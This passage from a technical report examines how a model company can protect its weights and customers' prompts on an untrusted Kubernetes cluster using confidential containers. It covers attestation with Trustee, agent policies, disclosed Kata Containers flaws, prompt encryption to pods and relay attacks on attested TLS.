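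A replayed report contains an old challenge, so the broker rejects it. Even if the broker skipped this check, it would encrypt the data key to the public key in the old report. Whoever replayed the report could not decrypt the data key, because the matching private key was only ever in the memory of the guest that produced the report.

#### Defaults that release too much

Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* warns that the default resource policy allows any request whose evidence does not come from the project's test tool. The policy requires a TEE but does not check what software runs inside it. The customer's administrator could start a genuine confidential virtual machine with a program that prints whatever key it receives, and the default policy would release the data key to it. The company must replace this policy before loading any keys.

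The documentation's stricter examples require an affirming status for the processor, but none of them checks a GPU, so the model company has to add that check.

NVIDIA's *Attestation* suggests a quick test in which a client outside any TEE requests a key and should receive the answer "Access denied by policy". This confirms that the broker is running, but it does not show that the policy is strict, because the default policy refuses the same request. A more informative test would use a real TEE running an unapproved guest.

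An affirming status can hide a problem. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for attestation results. Its sample token gives an affirming status to the processor and to the system as a whole, yet it also lists the processor's firmware as "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories. The sample only illustrates the format, but a policy that checked only the overall status would release the key to that machine. The policy above therefore checks the firmware separately.

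### Where reference values come from

Every comparison depends on the list of approved values, so someone who can add to the list can get the key without attacking any hardware. Hardware makers publish the approved values for their firmware, whoever builds the guest image can calculate its measurements, and the model company calculates the digest of its own initdata.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the confidential computing software provider and the platform operator register the reference values. In the example, the platform operator is the customer, and the arrangement is meant to exclude the customer's administrators. The customer can report which firmware its servers run, but the model company or its appointed key-release authority should decide whether to approve that firmware.

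Trustee's reference value service normally expects signed messages, but by default it also accepts an unsigned format meant for testing. The project's tool for registering values connects directly to this service without using the broker's administrator key. Anyone who can reach the service over the network could therefore apparently approve their own guest. The company should turn off the test format and block outside access to the service.

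#### Reproducible builds

It is better to calculate a reference value from the source code than to start the guest once and approve the measurement in its report. Approving the reported measurement is easier, but if someone has already tampered with the image, this approves the tampered version. Calculating the value works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. Timestamps and changing library versions often prevent this.

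Yang and colleagues built the guest image for dstack-capsule so that identical inputs give identical files and therefore the same measurements. An outsider can repeat the build and compare the result. This would also let the customer in the example confirm that the guest handling its prompts matches the source code its auditors reviewed.

Asad and colleagues take another approach for C8s. Their build system, Kettle, runs inside a TEE and produces a signed report that links the source code to the finished image's digest. A customer can check the report without repeating the build, but has to trust the TEE hardware and Kettle itself. They leave a detailed description of Kettle to a separate publication.

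Reproducible software can still have more than one reference value. In C8s, the launch digest also covers the starting state of the virtual processors, so a pod with 32 processors can have a different digest from one with 16. The model company should fix the size of the pod or calculate a value for each size it supports. During an upgrade, the list of accepted values has to include those for both the old and the new guest. C8s publishes the current and previous lists at an attested address, so the customer can check what the broker accepts without relying on the model company's word.

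### Showing that the processor and GPU belong together

A processor report and a GPU report can both be genuine but come from different servers. The customer's administrator could start the approved guest on a server whose GPU is not in confidential mode, then send the broker a GPU report from another server whose GPU is. Both signatures would be valid, but the weights would end up in unprotected GPU memory.

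Trustee addresses this with the hash from step 4. The guest collects the GPU's report first and includes that report's hash in the processor's report, so nobody can remove or swap the GPU's report on the way to the broker. An administrator could still try to give the guest a report from the wrong GPU before the guest computes the hash. The proof therefore also depends on the approved guest software to ensure that the GPU it attests is the one that receives the weights from its driver.

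In the format that Kostal and colleagues propose, a field records whether the verifier has established that all the components are bound to each other. The verifier can set it to "true", "false" or "unknown", or omit it. The model company should require "true", because a report could be borrowed if the value is missing or unknown. Under the draft, a key owner releases a secret only if every component passes.

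The proposal assumes that the hardware does not change after attestation. If someone attaches another GPU to a running guest, the earlier result no longer describes the machine, so the system has to block such changes or attest again. The proposal also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. The example meets this assumption because each pod has one B200, but a pod that splits the model over eight GPUs would not, and its owner would also need evidence about the links. The draft covers only Intel TDX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the customer could reuse the format on its own servers but could not rely on the rest.

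### Relying on the vendors' verification services

The model company always has to trust the manufacturers' signatures, and some verification methods also make it depend on a manufacturer's online service each time a pod starts. In Red Hat's version of Trustee, the broker forwards the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and returns the result. According to Red Hat's *Discover*, this means operators don't have to collect firmware measurements by hand, and the guest needs no direct internet access because the broker makes the connection.

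If NVIDIA's service is down, however, a replacement pod cannot get its key. NVIDIA can also see when the broker submits evidence, which gives it some indication of when the customer starts its servers. If the service returned a wrong result, the broker would make a wrong decision even if the model company had configured everything correctly.

Trustee can instead check GPU evidence locally against measurements that the operator supplies. Red Hat does not support this mode in version 1.12 of OpenShift sandboxed containers. A customer that forbids all outside connections therefore cannot use Red Hat's supported configuration with an on-site broker. Such a customer would need the open-source version of Trustee, and someone would have to update the GPU measurements with every firmware release.

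Verifying processor evidence also requires data from the manufacturer, such as certificates, revocation lists and the security status of each firmware version. An operator can keep copies on site, but old copies will not show that Intel or AMD has since revoked a certificate or found a flaw, so the policy should set a maximum age. For a connected deployment, a few days would be a reasonable compromise between surviving an outage and noticing a revocation promptly.

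### The Weight Custody Manifest

A model company that sells to many customers may have to write these conditions separately for each broker and platform. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a proposed open standard for such conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest. Under the proposal, the model's builder signs a set of conditions that travels with the encrypted weights, and a broker releases the key only to infrastructure that meets them.

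The exchange described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) closely resembles Trustee's. The protected workload requests a single-use challenge. Evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the conditions require it, binds the challenge to a measurement of the workload and to a key for the reply. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness before encrypting the decryption key for that workload. The main addition is the portable, signed statement of conditions, which could let a model company keep its terms when a customer changes platforms.

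OPAQUE released a preview of the specification, a Python software kit and 91 tests. It reported running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. These results are encouraging but do not show that a single run tied a processor and a GPU to the same machine. OPAQUE also found that two independent builds of the kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is evidence of reproducibility but not of security.

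The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's logic, but not that a real server would produce acceptable evidence or that the broker would catch a false GPU report.

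The standard also cannot detect a forged report if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a genuine chip. Every scheme of this kind has this limit. OPAQUE states that builders can withdraw access later if conditions change. For a model already running, this works only if the approved software stops when its permission expires.

Imran Siddique of OPAQUE wrote in a later article, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, that an open format needs independent implementations. Until those exist, the model company in the example could use the manifest as a template for its contract and release policy. It would still have to test the full exchange on the customer's B200 servers, with real evidence and a key that protects nothing of value.

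## Limiting what the cluster can do to a running workload

Attestation shows that the guest started with approved software, but the customer's cluster keeps sending it instructions for as long as the pod exists. Kubernetes depends on these instructions, through which the control plane decides which containers a pod holds, what settings they get and who may open a shell in them. An ordinary pod carries them out. In the example, the model company wants to keep the weights from the people who run the control plane. The guest still needs their instructions to start the inference server, so it has to accept some requests and reject others.

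Most of these instructions reach the guest through the interface between the Kata shim, a program on the host, and the Kata agent inside the guest. The container runtime on the host passes the instructions to the shim, which sends requests to the agent. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) gives this interface as the main example of one that crosses the trust boundary. The agent checks each request against the agent policy, a set of rules written in the Rego language. The policy is part of the initdata, so the attestation evidence covers it.

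These are the channels that matter most for the weights and prompts:

| Channel | Request to the agent | What a hostile administrator could do | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting containers | `CreateContainerRequest` | Run another program beside the inference server | Allow only listed images and arguments |
| Opening a shell | `ExecProcessRequest` | Read the weights from inside the guest | Refuse |
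| Copying files | `CopyFileRequest` | Replace programs or settings | Restrict where files and links can go |
| Reading logs | `ReadStreamRequest` | Read anything the server prints | Refuse, or keep secrets out of the output |
| Environment variables | `CreateContainerRequest` | Change how the server behaves | Allow only expected values, and seal secrets |
| Configuration maps | `CopyFileRequest` | Supply a false settings file | Put important settings in the image |
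| Volumes | `CreateContainerRequest` | Supply false data or collect unencrypted output | Encrypt and authenticate inside the guest |
| Image downloads | `PullImageRequest` | Substitute an altered image | Download and check inside the guest |
| Changing the policy | `SetPolicyRequest` | Remove the other restrictions | Refuse |

A configuration map, or ConfigMap, is the Kubernetes object for settings that are not secret.

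### What a policy accepts and refuses

This fragment adapts an example from Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* to the inference server, with the image's digest shortened:

```
package agent_policy

default CreateSandboxRequest := true
default StartContainerRequest := true
default ExecProcessRequest := false
default CreateContainerRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some storage in input.storages
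  storage.source == "registry.example/server@sha256:4f1c..."
}
```

The `default` lines set the result when no other rule applies. The host may set up the pod and start a container that the guest has already accepted. It may not run commands in the container, so `kubectl exec` fails. It may create a container only if the request includes the image with exactly this digest, so a request with any other image, including a new version of the same one, fails.

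The fragment is still too loose for production. It does not check the container's arguments, which could turn on prompt logging. It also uses `some`, so one matching storage item is enough, and the request could include others that the rule does not check.

It is easy to make mistakes when writing a policy by hand. Red Hat's *How to debug confidential containers securely* (2025) prints a policy that refuses to copy a file into the guest if its path contains any of three strings, including `authorized_keys`. But the encoded copy of the policy in the article's sample pod accepts a file if even one of the three strings is missing from its path, which is true of almost every path. Both versions also allow `SetPolicyRequest`, which the host could use to ask the agent to replace the policy. Attestation proves only which policy the guest started with, so someone would have to review the policy to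 catch either mistake.

### Generating the policy

Genpolicy, a tool that comes with Kata Containers, writes the policy from the pod's specification. It combines fixed rules with data about the pod, such as its image digests. According to Microsoft's *Security policy for Confidential Containers on Azure Kubernetes Service*, the rules reject a container that has an unexpected command line, storage mount, security setting or environment variable.

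Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes the version in its Contrast product, which also blocks extra processes and input typed into a container. It warns that the workload's owner must generate the policy on a trusted machine. In the example, the customer can propose a pod specification, but the model company should run the tool that generates the policy and review the result. Neither should put a password in an environment variable before the tool runs, because the tool would copy it into the policy, which anyone with permission to list pods can read.

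Contrast's policies also have three documented gaps, each of which would matter in the example:

- The host can start containers in any order or leave some out. If a separate container filters the server's outgoing traffic, the server should refuse to run without it.
- The host can omit an environment variable that the policy permits. If a variable turns off prompt logging, omitting it could turn logging back on, so the safe setting should be the program's default.
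- The policy does not check the contents of volumes other than the container's own file system, including mounted ConfigMaps and Secrets.

The default settings on some platforms are much weaker. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells users not to run the default policy in production because it is permissive. Its sample replacement covers 36 types of request and blocks four: running commands, reading output, sending input and changing the policy. It still lets the host create any container, copy any file and set the guest's clock. Changing the clock could make an expired certificate look valid.

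If the policy allows any container to run, the model weights could be stolen. Containers in a pod can request secrets from the guest's Confidential Data Hub through a local network address, as Red Hat's attestation test does. A rogue container in an attested guest could therefore request the data key, and the request would reach the broker from an approved machine. Red Hat's optional check of image signatures can prevent this, but the model company should also restrict container creation in the policy. Red Hat's issue tracker describes a planned, more restrictive default that would block shells and logs unless the workload's owner overrides it.

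### Downloading images inside the guest

Ordinary Kata Containers downloads images on the host and shares the unpacked files with the guest, so the host can read and change them. NVIDIA's design lets a confidential guest download its own images, using a component called a snapshotter to make the host's container runtime skip its usual download.

The guest then checks what it has downloaded. Contrast records a digest in the policy when it generates the policy, and the download proceeds only if the requested digest matches. Alternatively, the guest can check a signature. It fetches the signature rules and the signer's public key from the broker after attestation, so the customer's administrators cannot substitute their own key.

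An exact digest suits the model company's inference server, which changes only with a new release. A signature is more convenient for images that change often, provided the signer withdraws versions with known flaws. With either check, the registry and the network can stay outside the trusted computing base, because they can delay or block the download but cannot cause an altered image to run.

### Settings, secrets and volumes

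A workload that needs a password or key from Kubernetes can use a sealed secret. Confidential Containers' *Sealed Secrets* describes two kinds, vault secrets, which point to the broker, and envelope secrets, which contain the encrypted value. Either way, the application receives the real value as an ordinary environment variable or file, so it needs no changes.

Sealing hides the value from the control plane, but an administrator might still edit the pointer so that the application gets a different secret. NVIDIA supports signed sealed secrets, which make these edits detectable. The loader in the example does not need a sealed secret because it requests the data key directly. Sealed secrets would be more useful for other credentials, such as a password for the model company's update server.

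Settings that affect security but are not secret, such as the limit on requests per account, belong in the image or in the arguments that the policy fixes. The customer can keep harmless settings in a ConfigMap, provided the server treats them as untrusted input.

For volumes that the guest encrypts, Red Hat supplies a helper container that gets the passphrase from a sealed secret. Red Hat's sample then runs a shell command in the application's container just after that container starts. Kubernetes sends such commands through the same channel as `kubectl exec`, so a policy that refuses every command would break the setup. The policy has to allow that exact command and no others. The encrypted weights in the example can stay on an ordinary volume because the loader detects altered data.

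### A signed list on each node

When the whole node is a confidential virtual machine, a simpler alternative is the signed image list in C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues. The node checks the list before a container starts, so an unlisted image can't run and leak data.

The build system attests which image digest it produced, the operator adds that digest to the list and signs it, and C8s's certificate service signs the version that the nodes use. The control plane has no part in these approvals. In the example, the model company would have to act as the operator, because otherwise the customer could approve its own image.

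A node list is easier to maintain than a policy for each pod. When an image changes, the operator adds one digest, whereas Confidential Containers needs a new policy and the broker has to approve new initdata. But the list is less precise, because it identifies images without checking their arguments, environment variables or mounts. Any image on the list can start, including a debugging tool approved for a different workload. The list also does not block `kubectl exec`.

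This makes it a reasonable choice for one organisation running many similar workloads on dedicated nodes. For a single valuable model on an untrusted customer's cluster, the finer control of an agent policy is worth the extra work. When each pod has its own confidential machine, C8s moves the check inside the guest, because the host can no longer detect which image the guest downloads.

### Three flaws in 2026

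In 2026, the Kata Containers project disclosed three flaws in these restrictions. Two were in the rules that genpolicy supplies, so users who followed the recommended method were exposed.

CVE-2026-41326, disclosed in April, was a flaw in the rule for copying files. The rule checked where the host wanted to put a file but did not properly restrict symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. According to NIST (2026), a hostile host could overwrite programs in the guest and extract data from its containers. An advisory for Contrast in GitLab's database states that this "effectively amounts to a full guest takeover". In the example, the customer's administrators could have obtained the weights.

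The flaw affected Kata Containers 3.4.0 to 3.28.0, and version 3.29.0 fixed it. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in Kata Containers* confirms that it applied to deployments with genpolicy's standard rules. The patch, reproduced in Solar Designer's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), requires links to be relative and blocks any that point upwards or sit in the top level of the shared directory. Operators could not close the channel, because Kubernetes uses it to deliver ConfigMaps, Secrets and the pod's network name settings. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and lists no acceptable workaround.

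CVE-2026-64676 was a flaw in the agent itself. Two requests for managing the guest's memory skipped the policy check, so no policy could block them. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026), a hostile host could slow the workload by forcing the guest to move or discard data in memory, but could not read that memory or run code. The host would have gained little, since it can already stop the pod. The memory-management feature is off by default, and the flaw's severity is 5.7. The fix is in version 4.0.0, released on 22 July (Vancsa, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*, 2026).

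CVE-2026-77176, published on 20 August, was a flaw in genpolicy's rules for creating containers, which did not check mounts and storage strictly enough. According to Huber's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026), a hostile host could mount content over sensitive locations, exposing confidential information or making the guest accept the attacker's input. MITRE's *Kata-containers* (2026) gives a severity of 8.1 and lists OpenShift 4 as affected by default. An assessment the next day recorded no known exploitation. Microsoft also listed version 3.32.0 of its Azure Linux package as affected, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-77176 affecting package kata-containers 3.32.0.kata0-2* (2026).

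Huber announced the fix for version 4.1.0, so an operator who upgraded to 4.0.0 because of the memory flaw would still need this later fix and should check that the installed build contains it.

None of the three flaws broke the hardware. The processor still encrypted the guest's memory, and the attestation reports were still accurate. With the copying and mounting flaws, the guest ran exactly the policy its owner had approved, but that policy permitted too much. The broker would have released the data key because every measurement matched.

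Upgrading the host does not fix a faulty policy, because the rules are in the initdata and the agent is in the guest image. Someone has to generate a new policy and replace the agent. The model company also has to withdraw its approval of the old versions, or the customer's administrators could deliberately start one of them.

Three flaws in five months is a poor record for software that the whole design depends on. Public scrutiny may explain why some of them were found, and researchers would probably find similar mistakes in less widely used products. The model company should keep the policy as small as the workload allows, because having the agent refuse a request type outright avoids the risk of a badly written exception.

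### What administrators give up

The same restrictions make the cluster harder to run. The customer's staff can still start, stop and move the pod, but they cannot enter it, and they may not be able to read its logs. Contrast allows log reading by default, while Red Hat's sample policy blocks it. In the example, blocking is safer because an error message could contain a user's prompt or the data key.

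#### Debugging

Administrators may struggle even to tell why a pod will not start. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting* says errors from confidential containers are "often not immediately understandable". A refused request can appear only as a failure to create the container.

Red Hat suggests four ways to investigate a fault:

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New test pod with a looser policy | Needs no change to the application | Useless if the fault does not recur |
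| Helper container that sends redacted logs to another server | Keeps the cluster's administrators out | Needs an outbound connection and careful redaction |
| Helper container with an SSH server | Lets a developer inspect the live workload | Gives that developer broad access to data |
| Guest image with debugging tools | Shows faults in the guest's own system | Needs a separate image |

The model company could debug most faults in a test pod with dummy weights. Its broker should never release the real data key to a debugging configuration. The broker can detect such a configuration because a changed policy alters the initdata digest and Kata's debug console alters the launch measurement. Edgeless Systems' *Advanced debugging* explains that Contrast's debug shell is also visible in attestation, and warns never to enable it with sensitive data.

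In the example, an SSH helper would keep out the customer's administrators but could let the model company's engineers read the customer's prompts. The two companies would have to agree on each use, and the customer could block the connection at other times. The model company would also need its own image and key, since Red Hat's article publishes the sample's private key.

#### Monitoring

NVIDIA's GPU Operator does not install its usual monitoring tools on nodes for confidential containers. The GPU's driver runs inside the guest, where tools on the host cannot reach it. The host can still get basic processor and memory usage figures if the policy allows it.

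The inference server can publish the rest itself, such as GPU temperature, free memory and requests per second. The model company should decide which figures to include and keep prompts out of them. Kubernetes can check a container's health by running a command inside it, but the policy would refuse that command, so the operator should use a network check instead.

#### Adding helper containers automatically

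Many clusters automatically add a network proxy or log collector to every new pod. The agent policy blocks any container it does not list, so these additions break a confidential pod. To keep one, the customer has to add it to the specification before the model company generates the policy. The model company then has to review the added container's image, since it will run in the same guest as the weights.

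Automation can still help with the routine parts. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes how the policy tool Kyverno can add the runtime setting and initdata to each pod and reject malformed ones early. This makes deployment easier, but Kyverno cannot establish trust because it runs in the untrusted control plane. In the example, the model company would write the initdata, the customer's platform team would have Kyverno insert it, and attestation would reveal any change made along the way.

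## Getting users' data in and out without exposing it

Suppose one of the customer's employees asks the model to summarise a confidential redundancy plan. The customer does not want the model company to read that prompt, and may not want its own system administrators to read it either. The agent policy keeps administrators out of the guest, but the prompt has to cross the rest of the cluster to reach the guest.

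### Where the encryption normally ends

TLS normally protects the prompt only as far as the edge of the cluster. Some load balancers, which spread connections over several machines, decrypt it there. Others pass it on, still encrypted, to the ingress controller, a gateway that usually decrypts each request to read its address and choose a service. The prompt then travels over the internal network unencrypted by default.

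A service mesh can encrypt that last stretch. It typically puts a small proxy beside each program, and the proxies encrypt the traffic between them. But each proxy decrypts what it receives, and the mesh usually gets its certificates from a service inside the cluster. An administrator who controls that service can issue a certificate to a program of their own.

The gateway and proxies also keep logs, usually of addresses, times and sizes, but an administrator can often turn on more detailed logging. The answer travels back along the same route, so anyone who could read the prompt can also read the answer.

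### Why the user needs a separate check

The model company's broker has already verified the guest, but only to protect the weights. It would release the data key even to an approved image that copied every prompt to the model company.

Red Hat, following the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, therefore calls for "mutual attestation". The model's provider verifies the TEE before releasing the key to the weights, and the user verifies that the TEE runs the approved software before sending any data. The name is slightly misleading, because both parties verify the same TEE rather than attesting to each other.

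Each client has to check the guest when it connects. Red Hat describes both checks as happening before the weights are loaded, which is too early for users who arrive weeks later. The customer can use the same list of measurements as the model company, provided someone the customer trusts has reviewed the software that was measured.

### Checking the server before sending anything

Solstone, a journal app, shows what such a client does. It normally runs its AI model on the user's own computer, but users with older computers can pay to run the same model on a confidential machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, the app asks that machine for evidence before it sends even a login credential. It then checks four things:

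- AMD's signature on the processor's report.
- A fresh signed statement of what the machine loaded at start-up, from its virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip in many PCs).
- The GPU's evidence, against NVIDIA's root certificates.
- The processor's firmware version, which the app reads from the chip's own certificate and compares with a minimum.

If any check fails, the app sends nothing and does not fall back to another service. An attacker can easily make attestation fail, so a client that then switched to an ordinary connection would expose the prompt.

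The developers compile the expected values into the app's open-source release, so they cannot change what the app accepts without visibly shipping a new version to everyone. But a change to the server's measured software can also require an app update.

In the example, the customer could install a similar client on its employees' laptops. An ordinary web browser is a poor substitute because it does not check attestation itself, and a script that did so would normally come from the server it was meant to check.

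### How outsiders inspect the software

A matching measurement reassures the user only if someone independent has examined the software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests too large for an iPhone or Mac. It publishes its approved measurements in a transparency log, as Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) note in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. Apple also publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, and its devices will not send a request to a server whose software is not in the log.

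A transparency log is a list that its operator can add to but not secretly edit. It usually combines the entries in a tree of hashes, so changing an old entry changes the hash at the top. If Apple built a special version of its software to spy on one user, it would have to list that version in the log, where researchers could notice it. The operator could still try to show different lists to different people, so readers or independent witnesses need to compare the lists they receive.

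Meta has relied on published audits for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta is extending the system to its glasses. In January 2025, Meta hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review WhatsApp's message summaries. The 76-page report (NCC Group, 2025) covers the cryptography, the use of TEEs and possible attacks on the service.

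Trail of Bits also audited the WhatsApp system and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. In one, the server loaded some of its configuration after the hardware had taken its measurement, so an attacker could have injected code without changing the measurement. In another, the verifier accepted the firmware version the machine reported instead of reading it from AMD's certificate. Meta resolved 16 of the problems before launch.

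Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) object that neither an audit nor a log makes such a service equivalent to end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation can read it. They wrote *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

### An attested gateway or encryption to the pod

A client that checks a server's attestation report also needs to know that its connection ends at that server. Attested TLS links the two by including something about the connection, such as the server's public key, in the report. An ordinary gateway breaks this link because it ends the client's TLS connection and opens a different one to the server, so the server's report refers to a connection the client is not using (Ritz, 2026, *SEAT Proxies*).

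C8s, the design by Asad and colleagues, offers two ways around this. By default, the gateway runs in a TEE and generates its TLS key pair there, and the attestation report covers the public key. The client checks the report against a signed list and then uses TLS as usual. Behind the gateway, the prompt travels over connections that require certificates held only by attested workloads.

The other option is to encrypt the prompt to the pods that run the model, so that even the gateway cannot read it. The client does not know which pod will answer, and Kubernetes may replace a pod at any moment, so it encrypts for all of them:

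1. The client downloads a list of the pods' public keys, signed by C8s's certificate service.
2. It generates a fresh symmetric key and encrypts the prompt once.
3. It encrypts that symmetric key separately to each pod's public key and puts the results in the header.
4. Whichever pod receives the request uses its private key to recover the symmetric key and decrypts the prompt.

Each extra recipient adds about 64 bytes to the header. Asad and colleagues calculate 6.4 KB for 100 pods and call this negligible. That is small compared with a long document but several times the size of a one-line question. With the example's eight pods on a server, the header would grow by about half a kilobyte.

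| Point on the route | Ordinary cluster | Attested gateway | Encryption to the pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Readable if it ends TLS | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Gateway | Readable | Decrypted inside a TEE | Encrypted |
| Internal network | Readable by default | Encrypted again | Encrypted |
| Inference server's memory | Readable with root access | Protected by the TEE | Protected by the TEE |
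| Inference server's logs | Readable | Depends on the program | Depends on the program |

Encrypting to the pods has drawbacks besides size. The client does not check each pod's attestation itself, so it has to trust the certificate service that signed the list. Every pod on the list can decrypt every request, so an attacker who stole one pod's private key could read all the requests encrypted to that pod, including any they had recorded earlier. Current TLS uses temporary keys for each connection to prevent such later decryption. The pods should therefore replace their keys often.

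In the example, encrypting data all the way to the pods is still attractive. The customer needs special client software anyway, and its existing gateway could still check accounts and route requests without its administrators being able to read those requests. An attested gateway suits a service with many kinds of client, because each client only has to check one report and then open a normal TLS connection.

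### Relay attacks on attested TLS

*Intra-handshake.fail*, a 2026 paper led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, showed that a common form of attested TLS can let a client accept evidence from one machine while it talks to another. The security conference ESORICS accepted the paper for its September meeting. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), gives a technical summary.

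The problem concerns attestation during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which client and server agree on keys. Suppose the evidence covers a random number from the client and the server's public key. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker obtains the private key that the genuine guest uses for its attested TLS connections.
2. A client tries to reach the guest but connects to the attacker's machine and sends its random number.
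3. The attacker opens a separate connection to the guest and passes on the number. The guest returns genuine evidence that covers it.
4. The attacker forwards the evidence and uses the stolen key to complete its own handshake with the client.
5. The client finds everything in order and sends the prompt. The attacker reads it, forwards it to the guest and returns the real answer.

The user would not notice the attack. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for countering physical attacks on TEEs, the attacker does not need the stolen key if the attestation evidence covers only a random number.

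#### What the researchers tested

Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, to model seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection. Each uses some combination of the client's random numbers, the server's public key and a value computed early in the handshake, and none stopped the relay. They argue that the evidence has to depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share, and that attestation only during the handshake may not be able to protect the keys that encrypt the data.

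Their result is a proof about the protocols' design, so it is more general than a single break-in. They did not attack a live service or publish working exploit code, so their work doesn't show how hard the attack is in practice.

An attacker's main difficulty is stealing the private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry in a vulnerability database, states that this takes physical access or advanced attacks such as side channels, which infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. Sardar and colleagues write that the scheme fails even without physical access. They add that a guest could generate a predictable key, and cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return poor random numbers while reporting success. The two accounts are compatible, since exploiting side channels or weak random numbers does not require physical access.

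In the example, the customer's administrators have physical access. But an administrator who can extract a TLS key from the guest can perhaps extract the data key or the prompts the same way. The relay also lets an attacker use another machine to intercept prompts for as long as the stolen key remains in use. This is probably more dangerous for a public service with many servers than for the one in the example.

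#### Affected systems and the developers' replies

The official vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697*, names only Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The research covers more systems.

| System | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published an advisory in March and two more in August |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July, severity 7.4 out of 10 |
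| Confidential Computing Consortium's trial version | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Privasys | Published advisories and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | Updated its specification, which the researchers still consider vulnerable |

Cocos AI's developers accepted the finding and published their own account, *TLS and TEEs*. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives a severity of 7.5 and states that no complete workaround exists. To reduce the risk, it recommends current firmware, stricter checks of the evidence, and certificates from a recognised authority for both sides of the connection.

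Meta's case shows how hard the problem is to spot. After Trail of Bits warned that its evidence might be replayed, Meta tied the evidence to the client's random number in the TLS handshake, one of the seven methods that Sardar and colleagues later broke. Sardar writes in the abstract for *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, a talk on the research, that the Trail of Bits review missed the relay attacks and that the vendors have acknowledged them. In September, the researchers still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

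Sardar and colleagues list 14 published advisories and vulnerability records, but that number overstates the evidence because three entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw and the most severe entry is not about TLS. That entry is a critical flaw in Contrast from August, in which image policies miss some substituted images. Contrast users should still fix it.

#### What the standards group is doing

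The researchers want developers to attest after the handshake instead. In the proposal Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the IETF, the client and server first complete a normal TLS handshake. The client then requests proof of identity over the encrypted connection. The server replies with its certificate, a signature and the attestation evidence, all tied to that connection, so evidence relayed from another connection would not match.

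With this order, an application could start using the connection before attestation has passed. A client can avoid this by holding back all data until then, as Solstone does. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's temporary TLS key came from inside the protected machine and blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds, with no changes to the application.

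The IETF group responsible, SEAT, has not chosen a solution. Its chairs decided in March 2026 to settle on a list of use cases first, according to IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. By October, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* still listed only the use-cases document as adopted, and the proposals for attestation during and after the handshake remained individual drafts. Sardar helped write the post-handshake proposal, so he has a stake in the outcome, although other participants have reproduced his results.

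The customer in the example does not need to wait for a standard. Its client should attest after the handshake and also require a certificate from the customer's own certificate authority. If prompts are encrypted to the pods, the relay would not work without a pod's private key, but a stolen key would expose the prompts here too.

### What an approved program can still leak

Once a prompt reaches the right guest, its privacy depends on the program running there. Shiina and colleagues note that a confidential virtual machine does not restrict what its software sends over the network or writes to disk. An approved inference server could include prompts in a crash report or save them on an unencrypted volume without changing its attestation evidence. Verifying a promise not to retain data therefore requires reviewing the code and its settings as well as checking attestation.

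One user's data can also leak to another. Inference servers often keep the intermediate results for a prompt's opening words and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The second user gets a faster answer and can use the speed to guess what someone else has asked. Shiina and colleagues prevent this in vLLM, a widely used inference server, by giving each user a separate cache identifier. They also make the containers' file systems read-only, keep temporary files in memory and turn off the option to move cached results out of the GPU. The model company in the example could adopt all of these settings.

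Encryption also leaves the size of each message visible. If the server sends every token as soon as it is ready, an observer on the network can estimate the tokens' lengths and perhaps guess some of the answer. Sending tokens in padded groups hides most of this information but adds a slight delay.

#### Recording every disclosure

The simplest defence is to block all outgoing connections except the reply to the user. That works for the summary of the redundancy plan, but not for an AI agent that has to search the web or book a meeting. A provider may also need some information to investigate faults or abuse. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, for instance, reviews individual conversations automatically and releases only limited, predefined safety signals.

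Shiina and colleagues built CORDE, a system on Confidential Containers that allows such disclosures but forces the program to record each one first:

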